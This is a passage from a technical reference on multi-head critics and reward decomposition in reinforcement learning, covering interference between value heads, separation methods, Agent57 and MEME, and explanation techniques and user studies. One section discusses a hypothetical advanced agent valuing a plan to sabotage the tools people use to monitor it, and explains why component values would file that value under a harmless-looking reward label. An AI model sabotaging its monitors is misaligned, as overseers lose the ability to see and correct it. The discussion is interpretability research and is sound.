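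On recordings held out from training, the network had lower errors than estimates from sampled futures for all six components, both for actions that the controller would take and for alternatives. The design covers the first two steps of the frozen-policy test, but Patel and colleagues never retrained the predictor with another component's rewards altered. They compared stalling weights of 100, 25 and 10, but the controller also lowered the video quality less often at the smaller weights, so its policy had changed too. Their network also trains on complete returns, without the bootstrapping that can compound interference.

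In another experiment, Patel and colleagues trained the predictor and the controller together. Giving the predictor's loss more weight made the controller worse without improving the predictions. They suspect this happened because the policy kept changing, which changed the returns the predictor had to learn.

Some training methods already include a phase in which the test would be easy to run. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* describes training the critic briefly before the image generator starts to change, which improved the final score for placing the correct objects in an image. A researcher could alter one reward during that phase and check whether the outputs of the other two heads change.

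### Giving a head its own network

Another option is to train the crash component alone in a separate network, on the same data from the same frozen policy. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses a separate network for each component. Each network assigns a value to every pixel of a camera image, and the robot acts on the pixel with the highest total across components. Separate networks rule out trunk interference, but the components can still depend on each other through the policy because they jointly determine which pixel the robot chooses.

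The comparison should use each head's error against measured returns, since two heads can disagree and be equally wrong. If the shared head has the larger error, sharing made it less accurate overall. The comparison doesn't identify which component caused the extra error, and it can miss opposite effects that cancel. For example, fuel training might raise the crash head's output by 0.3 while velocity training lowers it by 0.3, and the comparison would show no difference.

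A fair test also needs both a full-size and a smaller separate network, because a crash head with 256 trunk units to itself has far more capacity than one that shares them with eight others. MacGlashan and colleagues ran half of such an experiment with their landing models. They trained the component alone but didn't train a matching shared network on the same 2,000 flights.

### Rewards that occur together

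Two heads' outputs can rise and fall together because the rewards themselves occur together, so correlated outputs aren't enough to show that one head is leaking into the other. Zhang and colleagues, whose method MD3QN predicts the joint distribution of the components' returns, built mazes that illustrate this. The agent moves at random under a fixed policy, so the rewards can't influence its behaviour. In one maze, getting the green reward rules out the red one, and in another the agent gets both or neither. The green reward ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and averages 0.4, while the red ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 and averages 0.65.

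To simplify, suppose that there is one square of each colour, that there is no discounting, and that the agent in the first maze always reaches one of the two squares. Let $q$ be the probability that it reaches the green square from its current position.

| Maze | Green value | Red value | Correlation across positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or the other | $0.4q$ | $0.65(1-q)$ | −1 |
| Both or neither | $0.4q$ | $0.65q$ | +1 |

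Exact tables would show these perfect correlations without any leakage. Where $q$ is one half, the values are 0.2 and 0.325 in both mazes, even though the agent gets exactly one reward in the first and both or neither in the second. So one can't tell from two heads that predict averages whether their rewards coincide.

MD3QN can capture correlations between the components' returns because, for each action, it outputs 200 samples that each contain a return for every component. Its samples closely matched the actual returns in the mazes. On Atari games, they also showed plausible correlations. In *Gopher*, the agent has to remove holes in the ground to get at the monsters, so the points for holes and for monsters tend to come together. In these games the agent learns its own policy, so some of the correlation may come from how it plays.

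A predicted correlation can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and actual distributions, where zero means they are identical. Their chosen network scored 0.026, while two other designs scored 0.204 and 1.541 on the same kind of maze task. A poor network can therefore predict a correlation that doesn't exist or miss one that does, even when the environment and the policy haven't changed.

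A sounder check compares the correlation between two heads with the correlation between their average measured returns in the same states. If the heads are much more strongly correlated than the returns, the network probably introduced the extra correlation. This still doesn't prove leakage, because heads that lack the same input can make correlated errors. In Lunar Lander, the input omits the time since stopping, which would affect predictions for any component whose reward depends on the length of the wait, even in separate networks.

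### Decoding other components from the trunk

A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict something from a frozen network's activations. Here, it would try to predict the fuel return from the trunk of a network that also has a crash head. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes agents for a hidden state of their task, shows what precautions this requires. It scores a probe by

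$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}$$

where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If 90 percent of flights use little fuel, a probe that predicts high or low use with 95 percent accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5. A control task checks whether the probe could learn arbitrary labels equally well, in which case its success says little about the network. The study also probes data from random play, because an agent that keeps to a few states makes its situation easy to guess.

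Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is available. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) found that probes could predict success from the activations of frozen robot policies, even when comparing moments from the same task and time step. Using a probe to choose between candidate actions improved performance on some hard tasks, so the policies evidently hadn't made full use of the information in their activations. In a maze where the rewards always occur together, a probe could predict the red return from features that a network learned for green alone.

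### Editing activations and inputs

A researcher can test whether a network uses some information by changing that information and watching the output. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added directions found by probes to an agent's activations to try to make it solve puzzle levels by a deliberately worse route. *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares each edit with a random one of the same size. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds edits toward the wrong target as a control, and stresses that an edit should change the intended information without corrupting the rest.

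If a head is a weighted sum of the trunk's last layer, with weights $u_i$, adding $\alpha v$ to that layer's activations changes the head's output by $\alpha\, u_i \cdot v$. For example, suppose one trunk unit tracks speed and another tracks throttle use. The crash head weights them by −3 and 0, and the fuel head by −1 and −5. Adding 0.2 to the speed unit and 1 to the throttle unit lowers the fuel head's output by 5.2 and the crash head's by 0.6.

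The change of 0.6 doesn't show leakage. The crash head ignores throttle use, and it responds to speed because fast landings are dangerous. Perhaps the correct weight on speed is −2 and fuel training pushed it to −3, but the edit can't show where the weight came from. *Learning When to Think* (2026) draws a related distinction for agents whose actions come directly from a shared representation. Replacing a frozen agent's value outputs leaves its actions unchanged, while changing the value targets during training can alter the representation and therefore the actions. Edits to a frozen network show how it computes its outputs, but finding out how another reward shaped those outputs requires retraining.

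Activation edits can also produce activations that don't correspond to any real state, so there may be no correct value to compare with. Editing the input avoids this problem if the simulator can reproduce the edited state. Naderi and colleagues edited inputs this way to test their Crafter critic. The agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, and in 95.6 percent of the states they tested, the critic gave the highest value to the version with both, so it wasn't responding to the diamond alone.

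One could test a multi-head critic by editing an input that seems relevant to only one reward and checking whether the other heads' predictions change, but intuition about what is relevant can be wrong. In Crafter, giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the predicted value in 89.1 percent of the tested pairs of early and late states. Better tools may help the agent earn more reward, but they also indicate that it has already collected many of the one-time achievements. Similarly, a diamond in view could change the prediction of an accurate health head if the agent would cross dangerous ground to reach it. One can settle such cases by starting the simulator from both versions of the state, running the frozen policy, and comparing the change in each head's prediction with the change in its component's measured return.

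## Can training keep the heads apart?

A designer who finds that fuel training distorts the crash head can try to prevent this by choosing reward components that overlap less, so that the heads compete less for the same features. Another option is to change the network so that one head's errors can't change the weights another head uses.

Methods of the first kind usually learn the reward components from the total reward, whereas a designer often starts with a fixed list of named ones. These methods still help show what "separate" can mean, because each defines it differently.

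### Rewards an agent can collect separately

Any reward can be split in useless ways. With $n$ components, each could receive $1/n$ of every reward, or the first could receive everything and the rest nothing. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) rules out such splits with two requirements. An agent that pursues one component should collect little of the others, and every component should be worth pursuing.

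Let $\pi_j$ be the policy that collects the most of component $j$, and $V_i^{\pi_j}(s)$ the return it collects from component $i$. Averaged over starting states, the requirements become

$$J_{\text{nontrivial}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i V_i^{\pi_i}(s)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{independent}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{i \ne j} V_i^{\pi_j}(s)\Big]$$

and the method maximises $J_{\text{nontrivial}} - J_{\text{independent}}$. In words, it adds up what each policy collects of its own component and subtracts what it collects of the others. To stop components from vanishing early in training, Grimm and Singh give the most weight in the first sum to whichever component currently collects least.

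A network $F$ divides each reward into shares that are positive and sum to one:

$$R_i(s) = R(s)\, \frac{e^{F_i(s)}}{\sum_j e^{F_j(s)}}$$

In a small grid with a reward in each corner, each of the four components ended up with one corner. On three Atari games, the method seldom divided a single reward between components. Even in the least clear case, the component with the largest share of a reward received about 95 percent of it on average. But the components generally corresponded to regions of the screen, so a designer could not rely on getting one for sharks and another for divers. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, because it compares several policies from the same starting point.

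These results show how cleanly the method divides rewards. Grimm and Singh did not measure leakage between value predictions, but their design allows little of it because each component has its own network and a target based on its own greedy action. But the design also has no joint policy, since no agent acts on the sum of the values.

When an agent acts on the sum of the heads' values, independently obtainable rewards can make policy dependence worse. Suppose an agent is one step from a fork, where it can collect either 10 points from component A or 9 from component B before the episode ends. The components' separate policies collect 19 points of their own rewards and none of each other's, so the objective at the fork is 19 − 0 = 19. With a joint policy and a discount factor of 0.9, head A's value for stepping to the fork is 9. If the designer raises B's reward to 11, the agent chooses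 B and head A's value drops to 0. If a single action collected both original rewards, the objective would be 19 − 19 = 0, but raising B's reward would leave head A's value at 9.

### Heads that favour different actions

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents DRDRL, a method in which each head predicts a probability distribution for one part of the return. The network treats the parts as independent and combines their distributions into a distribution $F$ for the total return. Only $F$ is trained against the observed reward, which the method doesn't explicitly divide.

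A disentanglement term pushes the heads apart. For heads $i$ and $j$, let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the actions with the highest expected return according to each. The term compares the total return that the network predicts for the two actions:

$$J_{ij} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(s,a_i)\,\|\,F(s,a_j)\big), \qquad \ell = \ell_{\text{total}} - \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} J_{ij}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. Lin and colleagues use only part of it, the cross-entropy, and set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. They subtract the term from the loss, which favours heads whose best actions lead to different total returns.

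In *Seaquest*, where a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers, one of the two heads accounted for most of the reward when the submarine surfaced with divers, and the other when it shot sharks. An agent that followed only the second head hunted sharks until it ran out of oxygen. On six Atari games, with three runs each, DRDRL learned faster than Rainbow, a strong agent that predicts only the total return. Removing the disentanglement term hurt performance, so the term helped the agent play as well as making the heads easier to interpret.

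None of this measures leakage, which isn't well defined for these heads because no head has its own target. The disentanglement term doesn't fix this, because it can't detect a shift of value from one head to the other that is the same for every action and so leaves each head's best action unchanged. Only the limited range of each head's outputs restricts such a shift.

The heads also share a trunk. Lin and colleagues report that giving each head a different slice of the trunk's features was not enough for a good split. They instead multiply the full set of features by factors learned separately for each head. A head can thus scale down a feature it doesn't need, but training on the total still changes the layers that compute both heads' features.

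### Rewards that depend on different features

*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) bases the split on the information each reward requires. Its example is a small grid called Monster-Treasure, where the agent gains 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for touching a moving monster. The state contains all three positions, but the treasure reward depends only on those of the agent and the treasure, and the monster reward only on those of the agent and the monster.

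For each component $r_i$, the method, written RD², looks for the smallest set of features $s_i$ that predicts the component as well as the full state does. "Smallest" means lowest *entropy* $H(s_i)$, a measure of how much information the features carry. The best split of the reward into $K$ components solves

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{K} H(s_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i = r, \qquad s_i \not\subseteq s_j \ \text{ for } i \ne j$$

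The components should need as little information as possible, and each must need something that the others don't.

| Split of the total reward | Features for part 1 | Features for part 2 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | all | all | No, both need the same features |
| Everything and nothing | all | none | No, part 2 needs nothing of its own |
| Monster plus half the treasure, and half the treasure | all | agent, treasure | No, part 1 covers all of part 2's features |
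| Monster and treasure | agent, monster | agent, treasure | Yes |

In the full method, a network computes features $f(s)$, and each component multiplies them by its own *mask* $m_i(s)$, whose values lie between 0 and 1. A small network $g_i$ then predicts the component's reward from the masked features $\hat{s}_i$. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, where $l$ runs over the features:

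$$L_{\text{sum}} = \Big(r - \sum_i g_i(\hat{s}_i, a)\Big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{mini}} = \sum_i \log \sum_l m_{i,l}(s)$$

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i \ne j} \log \sum_l \max\big(0,\; m_{i,l}(s) - m_{j,l}(s)\big)$$

The first loss makes the predicted components add up to the observed reward. The second shrinks the masks, and the third favours features that one mask lets through and another blocks. The last two are approximations, because estimating entropies directly would be slow. Lin and colleagues also describe a version of the third loss that penalises a component's features if they can predict another component's reward.

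In Monster-Treasure, the network was trained only on the total, but it learned to distinguish two situations in which the total is zero. When nothing happened, it predicted 0.11 for the treasure and −0.15 for the monster. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster at the same moment, it predicted 1.92 and −1.84.

The Atari splits were less clean. The table shows two example predictions for each kind of event.

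| Event | Reward | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UpNDown*: jump on a car | 2 | 1.68, 1.98 | 0.34, 0.03 |
| *UpNDown*: hit a flag | 3 | 0.13, 0.35 | 2.85, 2.78 |
| *Gopher*: fill a hole | 0.15 | 0.12, 0.11 | 0.02, 0.03 |
| *Gopher*: catch a gopher | 0.8 | 0.21, 0.24 | 0.61, 0.59 |

In *Gopher*, the reward component that is mostly for filling holes also received more than a quarter of the reward for catching a gopher. A value head trained on that component would predict gopher points even if it made no errors, because the reward it learns from already includes them.

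Lin and colleagues then trained a value network for each learned component. The agent learned slowly at first, while the split was still noisy, but later learned faster than both Rainbow and DRDRL. They suggest this may be because when a reward depends on few features, its value can also depend on few features.

That doesn't follow for the targets they use, because RD² assumes the agent will next take the action with the highest summed value, as Zhang and colleagues point out in comparing it with HRA. If the treasure is next to the monster, the agent has a reason to walk toward the monster that it wouldn't have if the treasure were across the room. The monster head therefore needs the treasure's position to be accurate, even though the monster reward doesn't depend on it. This means that separating the rewards doesn't separate their values under the joint policy. The RD² experiments measured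 reward errors, the features each component used and game scores, but not leakage between the value heads.

These methods also don't suit components that a designer has already chosen. In Lunar Lander, the landing and crash rewards depend on much the same features, such as speed, angle and position, so RD²'s conditions may not allow a split between them. Landing and leg contact would score poorly on Grimm and Singh's objective, since a safe landing earns both rewards. Replacing the components with more separable ones would change what the designer's labels mean. If the components are fixed, the separation has to come from the network.

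### Giving each head only its own inputs

The simplest structural change is to restrict each head's inputs. Van Seijen and colleagues gave each fruit head only the agent's position and the flag for its own fruit. They recommend removing features that don't affect a component's reward, directly or indirectly. The other fruits can be removed under this rule if the head's target uses its own greedy policy or a random policy, but not if it uses the joint policy.

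A joint-policy head with restricted inputs $x_i$ can at best learn an average over what it isn't given:

$$\hat{Q}_i(x_i,a) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) \,\big|\, x_i\big]$$

Suppose a fruit worth 1 point is five steps away and the discount factor is 0.9. The fruit is worth 0.66 if the agent goes straight to it, but only 0.23 if the agent collects other fruit first and arrives on the fifteenth step. If both happen equally often, a head that cannot distinguish the two cases outputs about 0.44 in both. If the designer then doubles the reward for the other fruit, detours become more common and the 0.44 falls. The other components therefore still influence the head's output, but the output no longer depends on whether they will cause a detour in a particular case.

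Restricting each head's inputs also requires separate layers to process them, because a trunk that mixes all the inputs would pass the removed information to every head. Van Seijen and colleagues measured how the restriction affected the agent's score, not how it affected leakage.

### Stopping gradients at the trunk

A *stop-gradient* lets a head use the trunk's activations while preventing its errors from changing the trunk's weights. If $h(s)$ is the list of activations and $u_i$ the head's private weights, the output is

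$$Q_i(s) = u_i \cdot \text{stopgrad}\big(h(s)\big)$$

The stop-gradient doesn't change the output, but a training step on head $i$ now changes only the weights $u_i$. Another head $j$ doesn't use those weights, so its output stays the same. CAGrad adjusts conflicting updates but still lets every head change the trunk.

Something else then has to train the trunk. In *ADAPT* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the actor does. A simulated robot navigates dark factories using sound and depth sensors, and its actor and critic share one large multimodal model. A stop-gradient lets the critic use the model's activations without training the model, which avoids the need to train a second copy. The reward has three terms, for time, progress and success, but the critic predicts only their total. The robot reached its target in 90.6 percent of episodes in unfamiliar factories without background noise.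 This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient or show how separate heads would behave.

If such a critic did have one head per term, trunk interference could still occur indirectly. The actor learns from the composite value, so an error in the progress head could change the actor's training, then the shared layers, and finally the success head's output. Freezing the trunk prevents this too. Each head is then trained as a separate regression on fixed features, and if the policy is also fixed, the progress rewards can't affect the success head's regression. However, the frozen features may omit information that a head needs.

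The strongest recent evidence for blocking errors still comes from the Short-to-Long experiments, in which all the networks predict the same reward.

### Separate networks in Agent57

The most prominent use of a separate network for each reward is Agent57, the first agent to beat a standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari benchmark. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, combine two rewards. The *extrinsic* reward is the game's points, and the *intrinsic* reward is a bonus that the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent adds up their values with a novelty weight $\beta$:

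$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{ext}}(s,a) + \beta\, Q_{\text{int}}(s,a)$$

Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, from pure point-scoring to strong exploration, each with its own exploration weight $\beta$ and discount factor. It uses one network to estimate the value of the game's reward and another for the exploration reward. The two networks have the same design but share no weights.

Badia and colleagues' earlier agent, Never Give Up, used one network to predict the total of the novelty and points rewards. It could become unstable when the two differed in scale, noise or frequency. Separate networks can each adapt to the scale and variance of their own reward. Each also has its own optimiser state, the running record of past gradients that sets the size of the next step, so large novelty gradients can't shrink the steps of the network that predicts points.

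A small task called "random coin" shows the benefit of separate networks. An agent starts in a 15 × 15 room that is empty except for one coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the episode. The best policy for points goes straight to the coin, but with a large novelty weight, the best policy avoids it for all 200 steps to keep visiting new squares. As the novelty weight grew, the point-scoring policy got worse at finding the coin when a single network was used, but was much more robust with separate networks.

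Agent57's performance on ten of the hardest Atari games dropped by more than 20 percent without its separate networks. On *Surround*, separate networks raised Never Give Up's score from that of a random player to nearly optimal.

These comparisons don't isolate trunk interference, because they compare Agent57's design with a single network that doesn't split the value. Agent57's design both splits the value and separates the weights. Testing a version with two heads on one trunk would have distinguished the two effects. The comparisons also measure scores, not how accurately each network predicts its own reward.

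### Why separate networks still depend on the joint policy

Agent57's two networks share no weights, but both have joint-policy targets, so the novelty reward can still change what the extrinsic network should predict. In the coin task, suppose the coin is ten steps away and the discount factor is 0.99. The correct extrinsic value of a step toward the coin is $0.99^9$, or about 0.91, for the policy with no novelty bonus. It is 0 for the most exploratory policy, which will never pick up the coin. The coin is worth 1 point in both cases and no novelty gradient reaches the extrinsic network, so the values differ only because the novelty reward changes what the agent does next.

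Errors in one network can affect the other in the same way. If the intrinsic network overestimates an action's value, the joint policy may choose that action, which changes the extrinsic network's target. Agent57 also replays sequences of experience with large prediction errors more often, so errors about novelty may affect which data the extrinsic network trains on.

Fully separate networks would pass the frozen-policy test, but their value estimates would still depend on the policy once it could change. Only a different training target would remove this dependence, and the agent would then no longer reliably choose the best action.

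### What separation costs

Giving each head its own network duplicates the layers that the heads would otherwise share. The Lunar Lander critic with nine heads has 70,921 weights in total. Nine separate networks, each with a trunk of the same size and one head, would have 619,785, almost nine times as many. That is feasible for Lunar Lander, but not for a critic built on a large multimodal model.

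Separate networks also can't share useful features, which is probably why four isolated networks did worse than four heads on one trunk in the Short-to-Long experiments.

In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) write that Agent57 used two separate networks mainly to prevent interference between gradients. They went back to a shared trunk in its successor, MEME, because two networks need more computation and may learn more slowly when they can't share basic features. MEME beat the human score on all 57 games after 390 million frames of play, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. It changed many other things as well, so the improvement can't be attributed to the shared trunk alone.

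One of those changes targets a known cause of interference. MEME divides each policy's prediction errors by their typical size, which keeps policies with large values from dominating training. A designer could do the same for each reward component with little extra work. In MEME this helped overall, but less than the other changes did.

Another change makes the heads harder to interpret. Agent57 trains each network on its own error, but MEME trains both heads on the error of their sum. If $\delta_e$ and $\delta_i$ are the errors of the extrinsic and intrinsic heads, the two losses are

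$$\ell_{\text{separate}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\delta_i^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{combined}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_e + \beta\,\delta_i)^2$$

With the targets held constant, the gradient of the combined loss contains two extra terms:

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{combined}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{separate}} = \beta\,\delta_i \nabla Q_{\text{ext}} + \beta\,\delta_e \nabla Q_{\text{int}}$$

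The first extra term moves the extrinsic head in response to the intrinsic head's error. Suppose the extrinsic head is right, the intrinsic head is 4 points too high and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then lowers the extrinsic head as if it were 2 points too high. This would happen even if the heads were in separate networks, because the link is in the loss, not the trunk.

Kapturowski and colleagues acknowledge that the two heads no longer strictly represent extrinsic and intrinsic values. They accept this because the agent acts on the total, and because the combined loss made learning more efficient on most of the eight games they tested. A designer who gives each head its own target to keep its label meaningful may therefore need more training data to reach the same score.

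## What can be read from the heads about an agent's objectives?

Giving each head its own target can require extra training data, and one reason to do it anyway is that somebody plans to read the heads. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued for reading them because we can learn almost nothing about an advanced agent's reasons from a single value. The agent could assign a high value to a plan to sabotage the tools people use to monitor it, or to a plan to improve its own reasoning in a way they would welcome.

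Byrnes proposed splitting both the reward and the value into vectors with one entry per component, much as a multi-head critic does. The part of the agent that learns which actions to consider would still train on a single total. He expected the split to leave behaviour unchanged and to add a few percent to the computation. He thought it might also make predictions more accurate by giving the network a hint about how the reward works. The entries would show why the agent rates a thought or an action highly. For instance, if an agent got one reward for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's, a designer could see which command the agent expected a plan to serve. Byrnes thought this would make the value function less useless for interpretability, but wouldn't solve the whole problem.

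Component training and scalar training lead to the same behaviour if the values are exact. In trained networks the behaviour may differ, and the finance agents made different decisions under the two methods.

The sabotage case is also harder than the one about commands, because disabling a monitoring tool earns no reward of its own. Component values divide a plan's value by the rewards it leads to, whatever means it uses. If the agent expects the sabotage to help it carry out yesterday's command, the value therefore appears under "yesterday's command", just as it would for a harmless plan.

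### Explaining one choice

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the heads' outputs for the two actions. The result is a *reward difference explanation* (RDX), a list with one entry per component:

$$\Delta_i(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2)$$

Positive entries are reasons for $a_1$ and negative entries are reasons against it. If the components have weights other than 1, each entry must be multiplied by its weight. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares moving left with moving left while pressing "fire" in *Gopher*. The difference is 0.396 for the gopher component and −0.047 for the ground component. The total favours moving left by 0.349 because of the gopher component.

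With nine or more components, such a list gets hard to take in. A *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX) keeps only the entries that decide the matter. Let $d$ be the total size of the negative entries. The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive entries whose sum exceeds $d$. The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why that set can't be any smaller. To find it, drop the smallest entry from MSX⁺ and add up the rest:

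$$v = \sum_{i \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_i - \min_{i \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_i$$

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative entries whose total size exceeds $v$.

Suppose the agent's next action commits it to either the careful or the quick descent from the start of this reference. Suppose also that the reward has two additional, minor components, one for the craft's angle and one for the side engines.

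| Component | Careful | Quick | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | +98 | +90 | +8 |
| Crash | −2 | −10 | +8 |
| Main engine | −12 | −3 | −9 |
| Angle | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Side engines | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 82 | 74.5 | +7.5 |

The negative entries add up to 9.5. Landing alone gives 8, which is too little to outweigh them, but landing and crash together give 16, so these two form MSX⁺. If either were removed, 8 points would remain. The main engine's 9 outweighs that, so MSX⁻ contains only the main engine. This reduces the explanation from five entries to three. The agent descends carefully because the better odds of landing and of not crashing together outweigh the fuel use.

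In most tasks, one action doesn't commit the agent to anything, which affects how to read a small entry. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined a trained lander close to the pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. The MSX for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing consisted mainly of the velocity and position terms, which are *shaping rewards*, extra points that guide an agent while it learns. They concluded that shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agent's decisions.

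The heads' values show how much each reward component contributes to the agent's choice in a single frame, because the agent adds up these values to choose an action. But each value is based on the agent returning to the joint policy after that action. A lander that idles for one frame seldom crashes if it fires its engine in the next. The crash head's value for idling can therefore be small in frame after frame, even though idling all the way down would cause a crash.

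The heads can also correctly explain why an agent chose an action but wrongly predict what will follow. In a small grid called Cliffworld, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent with own-greedy heads stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Stepping up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode. For every other action, the gold head predicted extra reward from gold elsewhere, because its predictions were based on the gold component choosing all later actions. This correctly explained why the agent stayed, but the agent never collected the extra gold. When the researchers compared the heads with exact values for the agent's own policy, joint-policy heads ended up with almost no error, while own-greedy heads were far off.

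### Do these explanations help people?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) tested reward explanations on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. A second also saw *reward bars*, a chart of every head's output for every action. A third also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect each head, and a fourth saw both. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing any explanation of it, and at the end they described how the agent made decisions.

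The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. Reward bars alone did not significantly improve descriptions compared with the game alone, though the two groups that saw bars did better, taken together, than the two that didn't. The explanations did not consistently help with predictions. At three decision points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best, apparently because some people tried to consider everything they had seen.

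*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two online studies in which people judged which of two rewards an agent prioritises. After screening, 127 people judged agents that drive on a highway and 159 judged agents that play *Ms. Pac-Man*. Half the conditions included reward bars, which significantly improved the answers in both studies. Judgements remained difficult when the two rewards were similar in size. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars judged the two rewards correctly 44 or 55 percent of the time, depending on which moments of driving they saw, compared with 18 and 26 percent without bars.

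The highway result is more convincing than the *Ms. Pac-Man* result because its correct answers came from the rewards that the researchers had set. For *Ms. Pac-Man*, the researchers decided what each agent preferred by observing its head outputs and actions over several full games. Participants with reward bars therefore saw some of the same evidence that had determined the correct answers, so their advantage may partly come from simply reading the bars.

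*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) combined the bars with short simulations of a highway agent. In each simulation, the agent took its second-best action instead of its best one, then followed its own policy for a few more steps. In two studies, people who saw both the bars and the simulations understood the agents' preferences better than people who saw only one. A simulation can show when a head predicts an outcome that the agent doesn't reach, as in Cliffworld. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names six works that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation.

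### Why a penalty head near zero can mean the penalty works

The size of a head's output depends on how often the agent will collect a reward as well as on how much each one is worth, so it doesn't measure how much the agent "cares" about that component. One of the *Ms. Pac-Man* agents earned 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost, all with equal weight, but it concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them.

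With penalties, the size of the output can point in the wrong direction. Ignoring discounting, an accurate crash head outputs

$$Q_{\text{crash}} = -(\text{penalty}) \times (\text{probability of a crash})$$

The careful lander's output is −2, from a penalty of 100 points and a 2 percent crash risk. If the designer raises the penalty to 1,000 points and the retrained agent crashes in only 0.1 percent of flights, the output becomes −1. It is closer to zero because the harsher penalty made the agent fly more safely. The same thing happened in the stop/go task, where head B's predicted penalty vanished once the penalty was large enough to deter the agent.

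An accurate crash head can also be near zero because crashing is almost impossible where the agent flies, even if the agent gives crashes no weight. Comparing actions helps to tell the cases apart. The careful lander gives up 9 points of fuel for a safer descent, which an agent that ignored crashes and landings would not do. But the designer already knows the weight and the penalty, so they don't need the heads to find out how heavily crashes count. The heads add a forecast of how much crashing to expect while the agent pursues its other objectives.

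A strongly negative output is not a clear sign of concern either. In Anderson and colleagues' game, the heads for damage to friendly units were very negative, even for many actions that attacked an enemy. But the trained agent seemed to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. It had learned with Sarsa, so its heads predicted returns for an agent that still explored and sometimes hit a friendly unit at random. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the reward bars. The bars therefore made the discrepancy visible, although the training target caused it, not the agent's priorities.

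### Measuring a component's influence

A component can have the largest value without affecting which action the agent chooses. If the landing head outputs 50 for every action, it raises every total equally, so the best action stays the same.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore look at how a component's value changes with the action. They work with continuous actions such as engine throttle, and define a component's *optimal influence* as the distance that the best action in a state would move if a designer removed the component and found the optimal policy for the rest:

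$$I_i^*(s) = \lVert \pi^*(s) - \pi^*_{\neg i}(s) \rVert$$

The symbol $\neg i$ means "without component $i$". Computing this would require a new agent for every component, so they use two shortcuts. They keep the current heads, and instead of searching for the best action they take one small step uphill from the action $a$ that the policy selects. With a step size of $\lambda$, this gives the *influence*:

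$$I_i(s) = \lambda\, \lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \rVert$$

The composite with the component and the composite without it differ only by $w_i Q_i$, so the formula simplifies to

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\, |w_i|\, \lVert \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \rVert$$

A component's influence is how steeply its weighted value changes around the chosen action. Dividing this by the sum of all components' influences gives the *fractional influence*.

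Suppose the throttle $a$ ranges from 0 to 1. The safety head outputs $20a - 10a^2$, the fuel head outputs $-8a$ and the landing head outputs 50, all with weight 1. The composite is highest at $a = 0.6$.

| Component | Value at 0.6 | Slope at 0.6 | Fractional influence | Best throttle without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8.4 | +8 | 50% | 0 |
| Fuel | −4.8 | −8 | 50% | 1 |
| Landing | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0.6 |

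Safety and fuel split the influence evenly because the weighted slopes of the components sum to zero at the best action, unless that action is at the edge of the permitted range. Each component's slope is then equal in size to the combined slope of all the others, so no component's fractional influence can exceed one half. A larger share indicates that the policy's action isn't at a peak of the composite inside the permitted range. The measure is harder to interpret than it looks, because a component that the others outweigh can still have as much influence as any of them.

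MacGlashan and colleagues plotted fractional influence along one run of a two-legged walker on an obstacle course. Forward progress dominated except at two points. The falling penalty dominated when the walker was in danger of dropping into a pit, until it was stable again, and later when it got stuck. They inferred that an agent that can't move forward prefers standing to falling.

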